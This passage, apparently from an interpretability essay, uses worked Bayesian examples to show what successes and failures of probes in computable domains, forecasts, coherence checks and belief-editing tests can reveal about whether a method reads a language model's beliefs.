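A simple calculation shows what a successful test can and cannot establish. Suppose that, before testing a new method, a researcher gives it a 0.3 probability of working everywhere, 0.3 of working only where answers are computable, and 0.4 of working nowhere. Under either of the first two possibilities, the method would pass a test in a computable domain with probability 0.9. If it works nowhere, it might still use some shortcut to pass, with probability 0.1.

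Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observed result, then divides each product by their sum. For a success, the products are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.04, which add up to 0.58. Dividing 0.27 by 0.58 gives about 0.47.

| Possibility | Before the test | After one success | After two successes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works everywhere | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
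| Works only where answers are computable | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Works nowhere | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.86 |

The success raises the probability that the method works everywhere from 0.30 to 0.47, and it raises the probability that the method works only where answers are computable by the same amount. The two probabilities were equal before the test and remain equal, because the success was equally likely in either case. Further successes of the same kind can't raise either probability above 0.5.

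The table also assumes that the second success comes from a test independent of the first. Two experiments on the same model with similar prompts could succeed through the same shortcut, so the second would add less evidence than the table suggests.

To change the ratio, a researcher needs a test that the method is more likely to pass under one possibility than the other. For example, the researcher could settle every choice about the probe using programs, then apply it to planetary orbits before running the orbit simulator. Many shortcuts that work for programs won't work for orbits, so a method that works only in computable domains might pass with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. If the method passes this test after its first success, the probability that it works everywhere rises to 0.59, and the probability that it works only in computable domains falls to 0.40.

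Scoring a probe on forecasts whose outcomes later become known would be more informative. If a method that works only in computable domains would pass with probability 0.2, and one that works nowhere with probability 0.1, a pass would raise the probability that the method works everywhere from 0.47 to 0.81. The probabilities in these examples are invented, but forecasts are probably still the more informative test, because they have more in common with other open questions than orbits do. They are an imperfect surrogate, since a question settled within three months may differ from one about string theory in how much relevant evidence the model was trained on and how clearly anyone can state the answer.

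Researchers can also test two of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, coherence and use, directly on open questions. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but coherent beliefs should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. Similarly, the probability of a global recession by 2050 shouldn't exceed the probability of one by 2060. A method that fails such checks is not reading coherent beliefs.

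Passing coherence tests is weaker evidence, because many things other than a model's beliefs are coherent, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's example of what most Westerners believe. Mallen and colleagues tested a method that looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. When they fitted it only on easy questions in truthful contexts, it recovered 54% of the AUROC gap on hard questions in untruthful contexts, compared with 75% for the best method trained on correct answers. When they fitted it on questions from both kinds of context, as its inventors intended, it recovered only 15%.

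To test whether a model uses a supposed belief, a researcher edits the belief and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If the edit makes the model represent a drought as likely, its advice to a farmer should change. Herrmann and Levinstein caution that the expected change depends on the model's aims, because an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same belief differently. A probe that reads conventional opinion might also pass, if the model relies on that opinion when it gives advice. The test is therefore most informative for questions on which the probe's reading differs from what most people think.

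### What a failure rules out

A failure in an easy computable domain is often stronger evidence than a success. In the example above, one failure lowers the probability that the method works everywhere from 0.30 to 0.07, and a second independent failure lowers it to about 0.01. If a method can't recover the value of a variable that the model clearly represents, we have little reason to trust its readings on questions where we wouldn't notice its mistakes.

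This reasoning assumes that a method that works would probably have passed. If the probe was too weak, the failure is much weaker evidence. For example, if such a method has only a 0.5 chance of passing because the researcher fitted the probe on too few examples, a failure lowers the probability of "works everywhere" only from 0.30 to 0.23.

Weak probes are a concern, as the example of drag showed, and a linear probe can also miss a quantity that curves sharply as the state changes. Before rejecting a method, a researcher should show that the model has the information, for instance because it answers correctly or makes forecasts that depend on the quantity. Running the same procedure on a quantity known to be decodable also helps, because if the procedure misses that too, the fault is probably in the probe or the data.

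Fine-tuning can hide a failure, and Internò and colleagues think it did in the supernova simulation. We would have no correct answers to fine-tune on for an open question, so the frozen probe's result is more relevant, even though a better probe might have done well.

A failure on calculations counts against a method mainly for questions that also require calculation. For example, rejecting Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probes because they failed on mathematical word problems would have discarded a method that worked for remembered facts.

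Computable domains are therefore most useful for screening. If 100 methods matched the starting probabilities in the example, 30 would work everywhere, 30 would work only where answers are computable, and 40 would work nowhere. One test would remove, on average, 36 of the 40 that work nowhere, but also 3 of the 30 that work everywhere. Of the 58 methods that passed, 27 would work on open questions and 27 would work only in computable domains, and we could not tell these two groups apart from their test scores.
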